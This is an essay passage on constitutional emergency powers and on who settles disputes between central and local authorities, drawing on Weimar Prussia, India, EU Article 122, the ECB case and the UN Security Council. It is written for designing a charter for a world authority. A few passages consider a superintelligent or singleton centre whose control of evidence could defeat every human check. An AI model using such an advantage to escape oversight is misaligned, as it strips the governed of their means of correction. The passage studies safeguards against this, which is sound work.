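Drafters include emergency clauses because ordinary procedures may be too slow for an invasion or an epidemic, and because officials facing a disaster will probably act even if the law forbids it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman makes this point in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) by criticising Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60. If the danger lasts longer, the government has to break the law or stop responding.

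An emergency power is usually defined by a purpose, such as restoring order, rather than by subject, so it can apply to any competence on the list. In Germany, as Ackerman notes, the federal government can restore order in an emergency without regard to powers that normally belong to the states. An emergency clause may also change who has to agree, for example by replacing a unanimous vote with a majority.

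### Higgs's ratchet

The American economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and only partly shrinks afterwards, a pattern he called a ratchet. A passage that Lanke (2014) quotes from the book divides each episode into five stages:

1. Government grows at its normal rate before the crisis.
2. It expands quickly when the crisis begins.
3. It stays near its crisis size while the crisis lasts.
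4. It shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to its old path.
5. Normal growth resumes from the higher level.

The First World War fits this outline. US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to a peak of $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $2.9 billion by 1927. Prices had risen by about 60 per cent since 1916, so real spending was still two and a half times its pre-war level, an increase equivalent to steady growth of nearly 9 per cent a year. But more than a quarter of the 1927 spending was interest on the national debt, most of it left by the war, and interest payments do not give a government any new power.

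Higgs also thought that crises leave laws and expectations behind. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, people inside and outside government create the ratchet by using each phase to pursue their own plans.

Statistical tests of the ratchet have given mixed results. In 1985 the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson studied long spending records from several great powers, including Britain and the United States. They found that the largest wars tended to raise spending permanently, while smaller ones mostly raised it temporarily. The economist Randall Holcombe later pointed out that US federal spending grew substantially during the 1920s without any crisis, even excluding costs inherited from the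 First World War.

The results differ partly because every test depends on an assumption about what spending would have been without the crisis. Higgs's explanation also doesn't cover many of the transfers of power that Dardanelli and colleagues found in their six federations, because those happened in quiet years.

### Prussia in July 1932

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use armed force against a state that neglected its duties to the federation. It also let him take any measures necessary to restore public order. The national parliament, the Reichstag, could demand that he revoke them.

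Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people. Its government, led by Social Democrats, controlled by far the country's largest police force. In April 1932 the governing coalition lost its majority. The Nazis and Communists held most of the seats between them but would not govern together, so the old cabinet stayed on as a caretaker.

Franz von Papen, who became German chancellor in June 1932, wanted to remove the Prussian government. On 14 July President Paul von Hindenburg signed an undated decree for the takeover. Three days later, a Nazi march through a Communist district of Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg, ended in shooting that killed 18 people. Papen issued the decree on 20 July and became commissioner for Prussia. He cited the disorder, though his government had lifted a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers a month before the march. The army took command in Berlin, and the Prussian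 ministers gave up their offices without a fight.

The president had dissolved the Reichstag in June, so it could not demand that he revoke the decree. A new Reichstag met in September and voted 512 to 42 against Papen's government, but Papen had already obtained an order dissolving parliament again.

Prussia sued, and Bavaria and Baden joined the case. In October the constitutional court in Leipzig held that Prussia had not neglected its duties, but that the disorder justified a temporary commissioner. The dismissed ministers could still represent Prussia in the chamber of the states, while the commissioner kept control of the police and the civil service. The takeover had no end date, and it never ended. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner, which gave him control of the police.

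Article 48 had both a parliamentary check and a judicial one. The parliamentary check failed because the president, who held the emergency power, could dissolve the parliament that could end its use. The judicial check failed because the court restored the titles of Prussia's ministers but not their control over their officials. A charter can deal with the first problem by forbidding dissolution of the assembly during an emergency.

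### President's Rule in India

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the central government take over a state when the state's government "cannot be carried on in accordance with the provisions of this Constitution". The President usually acts on a report from the state's governor, whom the central government chooses. Both houses of the national parliament must approve the takeover within two months. Each approval lasts six months, and the takeover can last at most three years. Since 1978, extending it beyond one year has also required a national emergency and a certificate from the Election Commission that the state cannot hold elections.

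B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, hoped the article would remain a "dead letter", but national governments used it freely against rival parties. In 1977 a new government dismissed nine state governments run by the Congress party. After returning to power in 1980, Congress dismissed nine run by other parties.

The case that narrowed the article began in Karnataka in April 1989. The governor reported that 19 legislators had withdrawn their support from the chief minister, S. R. Bommai. Seven of them soon said that someone had obtained their signatures by misrepresentation, and Bommai offered to hold a vote in the assembly. The centre took over the state without one. In March 1994, nine judges of the Supreme Court decided his case together with several others. Their main rulings were that:

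- courts can review a takeover and inspect the material behind it, although ministers' advice to the President remains secret;
- a dispute over whether a government has a majority belongs on the floor of the assembly;
- the centre may suspend a state assembly, but may not dissolve it until both houses of the national parliament have approved the takeover;
- a court that finds a takeover invalid can restore the dismissed government.

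The judges found the takeovers of Karnataka, Meghalaya and Nagaland unlawful. They upheld the dismissals of three other state governments that followed the destruction of the Ayodhya mosque in 1992, on the ground that secularism is a basic feature of the constitution. Bommai received no remedy, because Karnataka had elected a new assembly more than four years earlier.

The centre used the power 100 times between January 1950 and March 1994 and 29 times between 1995 and 2021, according to one widely reported count that includes some union territories. The yearly rate fell from a little over two to about one. The judgment probably contributed to the fall, but between 1989 and 2014 no party had a majority in the lower house, and national governments often needed regional parties' support. In 1999 the central government gave up a takeover of Bihar because it was going to lose the vote in the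 upper house.

The judgment did help Uttarakhand in 2016. The centre took over the state a day before a planned confidence vote. The Supreme Court arranged for the vote to take place, the dismissed chief minister won it by 33 to 28, and he was back in office about six weeks after the takeover. The Leipzig court had given Prussia no comparable remedy. But a vote can settle only whether a government has a majority, not whether an epidemic or a rebellion is out of control.

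### Article 122 in the European Union

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the national governments in the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when supplies of products such as energy run short. Its second paragraph allows financial aid to a member country facing severe difficulties beyond its control. Fifteen of the 27 governments can approve either step if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the European Parliament has no vote.

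In 2020 the Council used the article to provide up to €100 billion in loans to protect jobs during the pandemic. It also used the article to set up the Union's €750 billion recovery fund, although every member country had to ratify the borrowing that financed the fund.

In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Council asked countries to use 15 per cent less gas and capped electricity producers' revenues at €180 per megawatt-hour. It also imposed a levy of at least 33 per cent on the surplus profits of oil, gas and coal companies, although EU tax measures normally need unanimity. These measures had end dates. The revenue cap lapsed in mid-2023, and an emergency ceiling on gas prices, which was never triggered, expired in January 2025. A scheme for buying gas jointly became permanent in 2024, but through ordinary legislation on which the Parliament voted, not through emergency powers.

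The Council's SAFE programme, adopted in May 2025, lends up to €150 billion for buying weapons. The earlier schemes responded to a crisis that was under way. Famà argues in *More Debt or Less Security?* that SAFE is instead meant to prepare Europe's defences by 2030, and that it shows common borrowing has become a lasting part of Europe's finances. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, objects that an emergency clause cannot give such long-term choices the democratic legitimacy they need.

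The Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to recommend going to court, Eunews reported. The Parliament sued in August 2025 (C-560/25), according to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), but asked the judges to leave SAFE in force until they ruled. The Commission maintains that Article 122 is the only proper basis for the programme.

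The first round of lending finished on 28 October 2026 with a €5.4 billion loan to Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). Nobody had reported a judgment by then. A ruling against SAFE would come after governments had planned around the money.

In the third case, the Council used Article 122 to remove a veto. The EU froze Russia's central-bank reserves, now about €210 billion, after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Member governments had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by voting no. In December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to ban all transfers of the reserves by majority vote, with Hungary and Slovakia opposed.

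The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. Before it ends, Russia must stop the war, pay enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the Union, and cease to pose a serious risk to the Union's economy. The Commission must review the ban every year, starting by the end of 2026, but only the Council can wind it down, by adopting an amendment that the Commission has proposed. Ending the ban therefore requires action by the Commission and a majority of governments, whereas the old freeze ended automatically unless every government agreed to continue it.

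There was a good case for stopping any one government from releasing the money, but the legal basis is more doubtful. The regulation treats a ban on transfers as economic policy, on the grounds that Russia would spend the money on war and sabotage and so damage the Union's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is foreign policy and that deciding it by majority vote violates the principle of conferral.

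The Russian central bank sued on 27 February 2026, claiming violations of its property rights, access to justice and sovereign immunity, Euronews (2026) reported. The General Court had not ruled by early October, when it let 12 member countries, the Commission and the Union's foreign policy chief join the case, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). The bank has since filed two more actions. One challenges the terms of an EU loan to Ukraine, according to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*. The other challenges a rule that lets courts in the EU refuse to enforce certain Russian judgments. Világgazdaság's *Moszkva elébe megy Brüsszelnek* (2026) links it to a Moscow court's order that Euroclear, the Belgian depository holding most of the money, pay the bank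 about €200 billion.

Hungary's previous government had brought a separate case over the income from the frozen assets. The judges dismissed it because it concerned foreign policy, which they mostly cannot review, as Censor.NET reported in *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government*. Each EU government can normally veto foreign policy decisions that judges have little power to review, whereas judges can review measures under Article 122, which no single government can veto. A charter should not let the centre choose whether to avoid the veto or judicial review.

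### Time limits, separate offices and judges

In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator, who held vast military and police powers. According to Ackerman, the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator served at most six months, could not renew his term and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and finds that none overstayed his term.

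The Roman dictatorship eventually lost its time limit. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had won civil wars and commanded armies that nobody in Rome could resist. A singleton would have that kind of power from the beginning. A charter can still bar whoever declares an emergency from using the emergency powers, but this would do little if copies of the same AI system both declared the emergency and used the powers.

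A sunset clause makes a power lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it, and its value depends on who that is. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the President extends it. Presidents have extended the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the President can veto the result, as Donald Trump did in 2019. (The UN Security Council's general duties on terrorism, imposed after the attacks of September 2001, have no end date at all.)

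Judges can decide whether an emergency meets the charter's conditions, but they tend to defer to the government when the danger seems greatest. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress did not approve compensation for those held in the camps until 1988. Ackerman thinks this slow correction worked tolerably when crises were rare, but he expects terrorist attacks to be too frequent for it to keep working.

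### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes making an emergency harder to renew each time. The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then authorise the emergency for two or three months. Each renewal lasts two months. The first needs 60 per cent of the votes, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

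In an assembly of 100 members who all vote, with a first authorisation of two months, the scheme works like this:

| Vote | Authorises the emergency until | Votes needed | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | End of month 2 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | End of month 4 | 60 | 41 |
| Third | End of month 6 | 70 | 31 |
| Later votes | Two more months each time | 80 | 21 |

A governing party with 62 seats can start the emergency and renew it once without help. It then needs 8 votes from other parties to get past month 4, and 18 to get past month 6. Knowing it will need its opponents later, the government has a reason to use its powers mildly from the start. The party also can't let the emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day with 51 votes. After a lapse at the 80 per cent stage, a new declaration needs 80 votes, and the threshold then falls in the same two-month steps.

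South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a simple majority at first and 60 per cent for later renewals. When Ackerman wrote, one party held 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 per cent), so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties.

The rising threshold protects a large minority better than it protects a single unit. If an emergency applies only to one unit with 5 seats, the other 95 members can renew it for as long as they like. If the dispute is about who governs that unit, the Indian remedy suits the case better because it returns the question to the unit's own legislature.

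The threshold could also let 21 members block a necessary measure during a real catastrophe, or trade their votes for something unrelated. Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks that frighten a country without threatening to overthrow its government, and he concedes that unlimited power may be a plausible response to a threat to the state's survival. A world authority would have to plan for threats to survival, such as an engineered virus that spreads for two years. One compromise is to let a simple majority keep renewing a short list of measures, such as quarantine, and to require the rising majorities for everything else.

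### Checking the evidence of danger

All of these votes depend on the voters being able to find out whether the danger is real. In August 1964 the US government told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for a second time. Three days after the supposed attack, Congress authorised the use of force by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, margins that would have satisfied any supermajority rule. The second attack almost certainly never happened. A historian at the National Security Agency, which had intercepted the North Vietnamese messages, later concluded that officials had left out most of the intercepts that contradicted the story.

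Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. The opposition would nominate three of its members for chair, and the governing party would pick one. The committees would see every document immediately and report to the legislature before each renewal, in secret session if necessary. In 1964 such a committee might have found the missing intercepts, because they were on paper and a person could read them.

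If the centre is a superintelligent system, the committee may be unable to tell whether the files are complete or their reasoning is sound. Rost argues that when a governor is far more capable than the governed, checks that used to be independent start to fail together because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. The judge, the opposition committee and the 21 dissenting members would then all rely on the centre's account of the danger.

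The units can protect themselves by keeping instruments of their own. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban runs more than 300 stations and laboratories, which record tremors, sounds and radioactive particles. It sends the data to member governments, and each decides for itself whether a nuclear explosion took place. A charter could require the centre to support a declaration of emergency with measurements that the units' own laboratories can repeat. A new virus or a missile launch would leave such evidence.

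A warning based only on the centre's forecast is harder to check. If it is correct, the damage might be done before the units can confirm it. The charter could let such a warning justify only short measures that the units can undo, such as closing a laboratory for a month. Demolishing the laboratory or replacing a unit's government would have to wait for outside confirmation. The charter would also have to treat repeated closures as one emergency, or the centre could keep the laboratory shut for years by issuing a new forecast every month.

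## Choosing who settles disputes over the boundary

When a centre closes a laboratory for a month and then closes it again after a new warning, somebody has to decide whether the second closure continues the old emergency or starts a new one. Every other limit in a charter raises the same problem, because the centre and a unit can read the same clause differently in good faith. A drafter can leave the decision to the centre's own court, the units' governments, the centre's legislature, the units' courts or a tribunal with members from both levels.

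### The origin of Kompetenz-Kompetenz

*Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide how far powers extend, first appeared in print as a term of criticism. *Die Erfindung der »Kompetenzen«* (Schönberger 2024) traces the term to the founding of the North German Confederation in 1867. Liberals wanted the federal legislature to be able to widen its own powers by amending the constitution, for instance to unify civil law. Hugo Böhlau, a conservative law professor, attacked the idea in an 1869 pamphlet called *Competenz-Competenz?*. Soon afterwards Albert Hänel, a liberal professor and member of parliament, gave the word a favourable sense in his theory of the federal state.

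The German Empire of 1871 gave its legislature this power, with a safeguard. Majorities in the elected Reichstag and in the Bundesrat, where the state governments voted, could amend the constitution unless 14 of the Bundesrat's 58 votes were cast against the change. Prussia had 17 votes and could block any amendment alone. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had exactly 14 between them, so they could block one only by voting together. In 1873 the legislature used this procedure to take over all civil law.

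Lawyers now also use the term for a judge's power to decide what existing competences cover. A body can have this power without being able to extend its own competences. The EU cannot enlarge its competences unless every member country ratifies the change, but its Court of Justice claims final authority over what they already cover. A court that interprets competences broadly enough can achieve much the same as an amendment, so a drafter who has secured the amendment rule still has to choose the judge carefully.

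### The centre's own court

Virginia had granted David Hunter land that Denny Martin, a British subject, had inherited. In 1813 the US Supreme Court ruled that a treaty with Britain protected Martin's title. Virginia's highest court refused to obey, arguing that Congress could not subject state courts' decisions to review by a federal court. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court held that it could review state courts' rulings on federal law. Justice Joseph Story argued that without such review, the constitution and the treaties would mean different things in different states. The Court then affirmed the original trial court's judgment for Martin, so it did not have to send the Virginia judges a second order.

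The Court of Justice took a similar position in 1987. Foto-Frost, a German company, had imported binoculars made in East Germany, and the Commission decided that it owed customs duty. A court in Hamburg doubted that the decision was valid and asked whether it could declare the decision invalid itself. The Court of Justice replied that national courts may find an EU act valid but only the Court of Justice may declare one invalid, because otherwise an act might bind people in one country and not in another. It then declared the Commission's decision invalid.

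Uniformity is a good reason to have a single final court, but it doesn't show that the court should belong to the centre, and the record of such courts is a reason for doubt. The EU law scholars Daniel Sarmiento and Joseph Weiler generally defend the Court of Justice. But in Verfassungsblog's *The EU Judiciary After Weiss* (2020), they write that it has "one blind spot", the limits of the Union's competences, and that in doubtful cases it tends to find that the Union has the power. Each member country nominates one of the Court's judges, so letting the units choose the judges is evidently not enough to prevent this tendency.

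The Privy Council in London, which belonged to neither level of Canadian government, did more than any other court to strengthen the provinces. A world authority would have no such outside court to settle its disputes.

### Letting each state judge for itself

Calhoun's alternative to a central court was nullification, which worked in three steps:

1. A convention in one state declares a federal law unconstitutional and void there.
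2. The federal government must stop enforcing the law in that state or propose a constitutional amendment that grants the disputed power.
3. If three-quarters of the states ratify the amendment, the federal government has the power after all.

With 24 states in 1832, the federal government would have needed 18 to restore its law, and seven could have kept it void. Madison objected that seven states could impose their reading of the constitution on the other 17. Calhoun could answer that a new federal power already needed the consent of three-quarters of the states, but the dispute is about whether the power is new, and his procedure assumes that it is whenever one state says so.

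South Carolina's convention declared that the tariffs would be void from 1 February 1833 and threatened secession if the federal government used force. No other state joined it. On 2 March, Jackson signed one law that let him use the army to collect the duties and another that lowered them in stages to at most 20 per cent by 1842. South Carolina then withdrew its nullification of the tariffs. Jackson no longer needed the law on using the army, but the state nullified it.

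The state got lower duties but no recognition of its right to nullify. Congress compromised partly because enforcing the old tariff could have meant a war. A central government that could collect the duty without that risk would have had much less reason to lower it.

### Votes inside the centre

Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Political Safeguards of Federalism* (1954) that the states' main protection against Congress was their place in the federal government. Each state has two senators regardless of its population, states draw the House districts, and presidential candidates compete for electors state by state. Wechsler concluded that Congress would be slow to intrude on the states, and that judges should seldom strike down federal laws to protect them.

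The Supreme Court adopted a version of this view in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985). By five votes to four, it let Congress apply federal rules on minimum wages and overtime to a city's transit workers, and held that the states should look mainly to the political process for protection. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that this made federal officials the judges of their own powers. The states and cities complained to Congress, which within nine months let public employers give time off instead of overtime pay. This is some evidence for Wechsler's view, though the states and cities won only a cheaper way to comply with the federal rule.

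State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, when a constitutional amendment gave the choice to voters. A senator can now please voters at home by supporting a federal programme that takes over work from the state government. The EU's Council, where national governments vote, fits Wechsler's theory better, although the other governments can outvote a single one on most subjects.

### The German court and the European Central Bank

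If national courts could readily declare EU acts invalid, EU law would soon differ from one country to the next. But if they gave up all review of those acts, EU institutions could expand their own powers by interpretation. Germany's Constitutional Court described this dilemma in 2020, after nearly three decades of trying to find a middle position.

In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved the treaty that created the European Union but said that EU acts beyond the transferred powers would not bind anyone in Germany. It would decide for itself which acts were *ultra vires*, or beyond those powers. In its Lisbon judgment of 2009, the court approved the next major treaty, called the member countries the "Masters of the Treaties" and added a second test, which protects a core of the German constitution that no treaty can transfer. In 2010 it promised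 to find an EU act ultra vires only if the breach was manifest and structurally significant, and only after the EU's Court of Justice had had a chance to rule.

A clash arose from a case about the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the euro countries. In 2015 the ECB started a programme of buying government bonds, known as the PSPP, to raise inflation to just under 2 per cent. By November 2019 the programme had bought almost €2.1 trillion of securities. Heinrich Weiss, a German businessman, and others complained that the ECB was making economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member countries. In July 2017 the German court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2018, in the *Weiss* judgment, that the purchases were within the ECB's mandate.

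On 5 May 2020 the German court rejected that answer. It held that the ECB's decisions were ultra vires, and so was the part of *Weiss* that had upheld them. Its summary, the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), gives this reasoning:

1. The ECB may act only on monetary policy, but buying bonds on this scale also affects savers, tenants, banks and the cost of government borrowing.
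2. The treaties require EU action to be proportionate, so the ECB had to weigh these effects against its inflation target. Its decisions contained no sign that it had.
3. The Court of Justice had looked only for "manifest" errors and had ignored the economic effects. Under so loose a standard, the ECB could gradually expand its own competences.

The German court gave the ECB three months to show that the purchases were proportionate, without finding that they were disproportionate. If the ECB failed to show this, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part. This was a serious threat because the Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases.

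The Court of Justice responded within days that only it could declare an EU act unlawful, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. In practice, the dispute was resolved indirectly, starting in early June, when the ECB's governing council discussed the programme's costs and benefits and adopted two decisions on its proportionality. The Bundesbank passed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry, and members of the German parliament could read them in its secret records office. On 2 July, a month before the deadline, parliament resolved that the ECB had met the German constitutional court's requirements.

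Some of the complainants disagreed and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment. The court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) explains that it refused because the government and parliament had wide discretion in how they complied. The court did not decide whether the ECB's reasons were good enough.

The Commission began infringement proceedings against Germany in June 2021, according to Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021). It closed them that December, after the German government accepted that Court of Justice rulings are final, according to the Commission's *December infringements package* (2021). The government also promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, points out that those means are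 limited, since a government cannot tell an independent court what to decide. He adds that the court's authority extends only as far as it can persuade the other branches.

Neither court gave up its claim. In December 2022 the German court again reviewed an EU measure, the borrowing for the pandemic recovery fund, and found no manifest breach. The bond purchases had run for five years before its 2020 judgment and continued afterwards. The court obtained only a better statement of reasons, though the risk of another such judgment may make EU institutions more careful.

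### The Polish tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal used similar language in two 2021 rulings. The Law and Justice government had changed how Poland appointed and disciplined judges, and the Court of Justice had objected. On 14 July the tribunal refused to recognise the Court's interim orders about the organisation of Polish courts. On 7 October it held that other Polish courts could not use EU law to examine whether the state had appointed judges properly. The German court had wanted more judicial review of the ECB, whereas these rulings protected a government's changes to the judiciary from review.

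In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Poland in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23). Its summary, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), gives two main findings. The first is that national courts may not decide the limits of the Union's powers by themselves and must refer any doubts to the Court of Justice. The second is that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court. In December 2015 parliament had elected three of the tribunal's judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled. When the tribunal met a year later to choose candidates for its presidency, eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote.

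Wahl (2026) notes in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* that the first finding covers national courts that invoke constitutional identity as well as those that find EU acts ultra vires. The finding therefore rejects both of the German court's tests, even though Germany was not a party to the case.

Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" of power. But the party had lost power in 2023. Polskie Radio's *EU court ruling reignites row over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) reports that the new justice minister used the judgment to call for reform of the tribunal. In a related case, the Court of Justice had fined the previous government €1 million a day, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's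 EU funds. The election probably mattered more than the fines, since that government did not fully comply while in office.

### Leaving the last word open

Neil MacCormick's account of two legal systems without a common superior grew into a theory called constitutional pluralism. Its supporters think it is better to leave unsettled who has the last word. Each highest court keeps its claim to the last word but avoids pressing it too far, because an open clash would harm that court too.

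This has sometimes worked well. In 2015 the Court of Justice told Italian judges to ignore time limits on prosecution that let serious VAT fraud go unpunished. Italy's Constitutional Court thought this would violate defendants' basic rights. It asked the Court of Justice to reconsider rather than defying the ruling, and in 2017 the Court of Justice gave way. Sarmiento and Weiler say the German court should have followed this example, though they admit that the Italian judges were also "carrying a big stick".

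In *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019), R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech argue that the theory protects governments that want to evade the law. Hungary is one of their main examples. In 2016 its government held a referendum against EU quotas for taking in refugees, but too few people cast valid votes for it to count. A constitutional amendment then failed in parliament by two votes. Within weeks the Constitutional Court, where the governing party had chosen most of the judges, ruled that it could already review such EU measures for their effect on Hungary's constitutional identity.

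Pluralists can reply that only independent courts deserve this deference, and that a court should claim a power only if it would accept every other national court doing the same. Both conditions are sensible, but someone has to judge whether a court meets them. When the Court of Justice made that judgment about the Polish tribunal, it claimed the final authority that pluralism is supposed to leave unsettled.

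### A tribunal drawn from both levels

Sarmiento and Weiler propose a mixed chamber to hear appeals from the Court of Justice on the limits of EU powers. It would have six judges from that court and six from the highest national courts in rotation, and the president of the Court of Justice would normally preside. A national government, parliament or highest court could appeal within a year, and the chamber could annul an EU act for a serious breach of the principle of conferral.

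The voting rule favours the member countries. At least eight of the 13 judges, or perhaps nine, would have to support an EU act for it to survive a claim that it exceeds the Union's powers. Six of the judges would be national judges, so an act would need the support of at least one of them if the threshold were eight, and at least two if it were nine.

A national court could still defy the chamber. Weiler and Sarmiento concede this in *The EU Judiciary After Weiss*, their reply to critics, but think defiance would become much less likely, because member countries would have had a real voice in the decision and would have accepted the chamber's authority when they ratified the treaty that set it up. The chamber might even make them more willing to give the Union new powers, since they would worry less about where those powers might lead.

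A captured court is a harder problem. In the original proposal, the national judges include one from the court or country that brings the case, so the Polish tribunal could have appealed in 2021 and sent its irregularly chosen president to help decide. The Good Lobby's *The political fight over Europe's top court* makes a similar complaint about a milder proposal that would give national courts a say before rulings against them. Weiler and Sarmiento suggest drawing the national judges from former presidents of the highest courts instead. That would help if a government had only recently taken over a court, but not for long if the government stayed in power and chose the next presidents.

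Weiler first proposed a version of the mixed chamber in 1997, and he and a co-author renewed the proposal in Verfassungsblog's *The Comeback of the Mixed Chamber* (2023). The EU has not adopted it, so nobody knows how the chamber's judges would vote.

### When only the centre can refuse

In each of these disputes, the losing side could refuse to comply. Virginia's judges and South Carolina's convention refused, and the Bundesbank might have. Under a singleton, a unit that loses a case has to comply, while the centre can ignore a ruling against it.

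| Umpire | How it protects a unit | Does the unit have to be able to refuse? | What it requires of a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's court | Annuls the measure | No | Officials who treat the ruling as binding |
| Units' governments | Suspend the measure locally | Yes | A need for local cooperation |
| Centre's legislature | Votes the measure down | No | Inability to act without the vote |
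| Units' courts | Forbid local officials to take part | Yes | A need for those officials |
| Rival courts under pluralism | Hold back to avoid a clash | Yes | Something to lose from a clash |
| Mixed tribunal | Annuls the measure | No, once it exists | Officials who treat the ruling as binding |

The three arrangements that depend on refusal would give the units little protection under a singleton. A unit's court could still publish a finding that the centre had broken the charter, and the finding might influence the centre's officials if any of them are human.

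A drafter could restore some of the units' leverage by making the centre act through their officials, as the ECB acts through national central banks. But a centre that has to ask every unit's health service for help may be too slow to stop an engineered virus. Requiring the units' cooperation makes more sense for matters such as taxation, where a delay only costs money.

For disputes that remain, a mixed tribunal seems the best choice. It can give one answer for everyone, as Story wanted, without leaving the decision to judges who all belong to the centre. Its voting rule can also require the centre to win over some of the units' judges each time. In the EU, governments might create such a chamber because national courts could otherwise defy the Court of Justice. Units under a singleton would have no such threat to bargain with later, so the tribunal has to be in the charter from the start.

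The charter must also say whether a disputed measure applies while the case is pending. A ruling five years late is of little use to a unit whose government the centre has already replaced. Irreversible measures should therefore wait until the tribunal rules, and it should have to rule within days when lives are at risk.

Even then, the centre has to accept the result. If it doesn't, it becomes the judge of its own powers, as the UN Security Council largely is already.

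## The UN Security Council as a working example of a global authority

The Security Council is the closest existing example of a world authority with a limited list of powers. It can bind all 193 members of the United Nations. The clauses that define its powers have not changed since 1945, but its use of them has expanded from ordering sanctions against single countries to requiring every country to make certain acts crimes.

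### The Charter's grants and limits

The United Nations Charter defines the Council's powers mainly in six articles:

- Article 24 gives the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, and requires it to respect the UN's purposes and principles.
- Article 25 commits members to carry out its decisions "in accordance with the present Charter".
- Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, lets the Council determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
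- Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, such as trade embargoes. (Article 42 covers force.)
- Article 103 makes members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under any other treaty.
- Article 2(7) bans the UN from intervening in domestic matters, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

The Charter protects domestic matters only until the Council finds a threat to the peace and orders enforcement, and it does not define such a threat. Article 25 is also ambiguous. It may mean that members must obey only decisions that comply with the Charter, or simply that the Charter requires them to obey the Council's decisions.

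A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a measure pass without supporting it.

No court has a general power to review what the Council does. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) advises UN bodies that ask, but it decides disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, so a state cannot sue the Council there. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the drafters rejected proposals to give the ICJ the final say on what the Charter means.

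### How the Council came to judge its own competence

The International Court of Justice first dealt with this gap in a dispute over the cost of peacekeeping. The UN had sent troops to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and the Soviet Union, France and several other members refused to pay for operations they considered unlawful. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court advised by nine votes to five that these were expenses of the organisation, which all members had to share. It reasoned that, without a final interpreter, each UN organ must determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". It also presumed that action suited to one of the UN's stated purposes was within the UN's powers. Marshall had reasoned similarly about the American bank, but the UN's purposes include human rights and economic cooperation as well as peace, so the presumption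 covers a wide range of actions.

Judge Fitzmaurice voted with the majority but was more cautious. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, he had no doubt that spending beyond an organ's powers was in principle invalid, but nobody had the authority to declare it so. The countries that had refused to pay also continued to refuse. A member two years in arrears is supposed to lose its vote in the General Assembly, but in 1965 the United States gave up trying to apply this rule to the Soviet Union.

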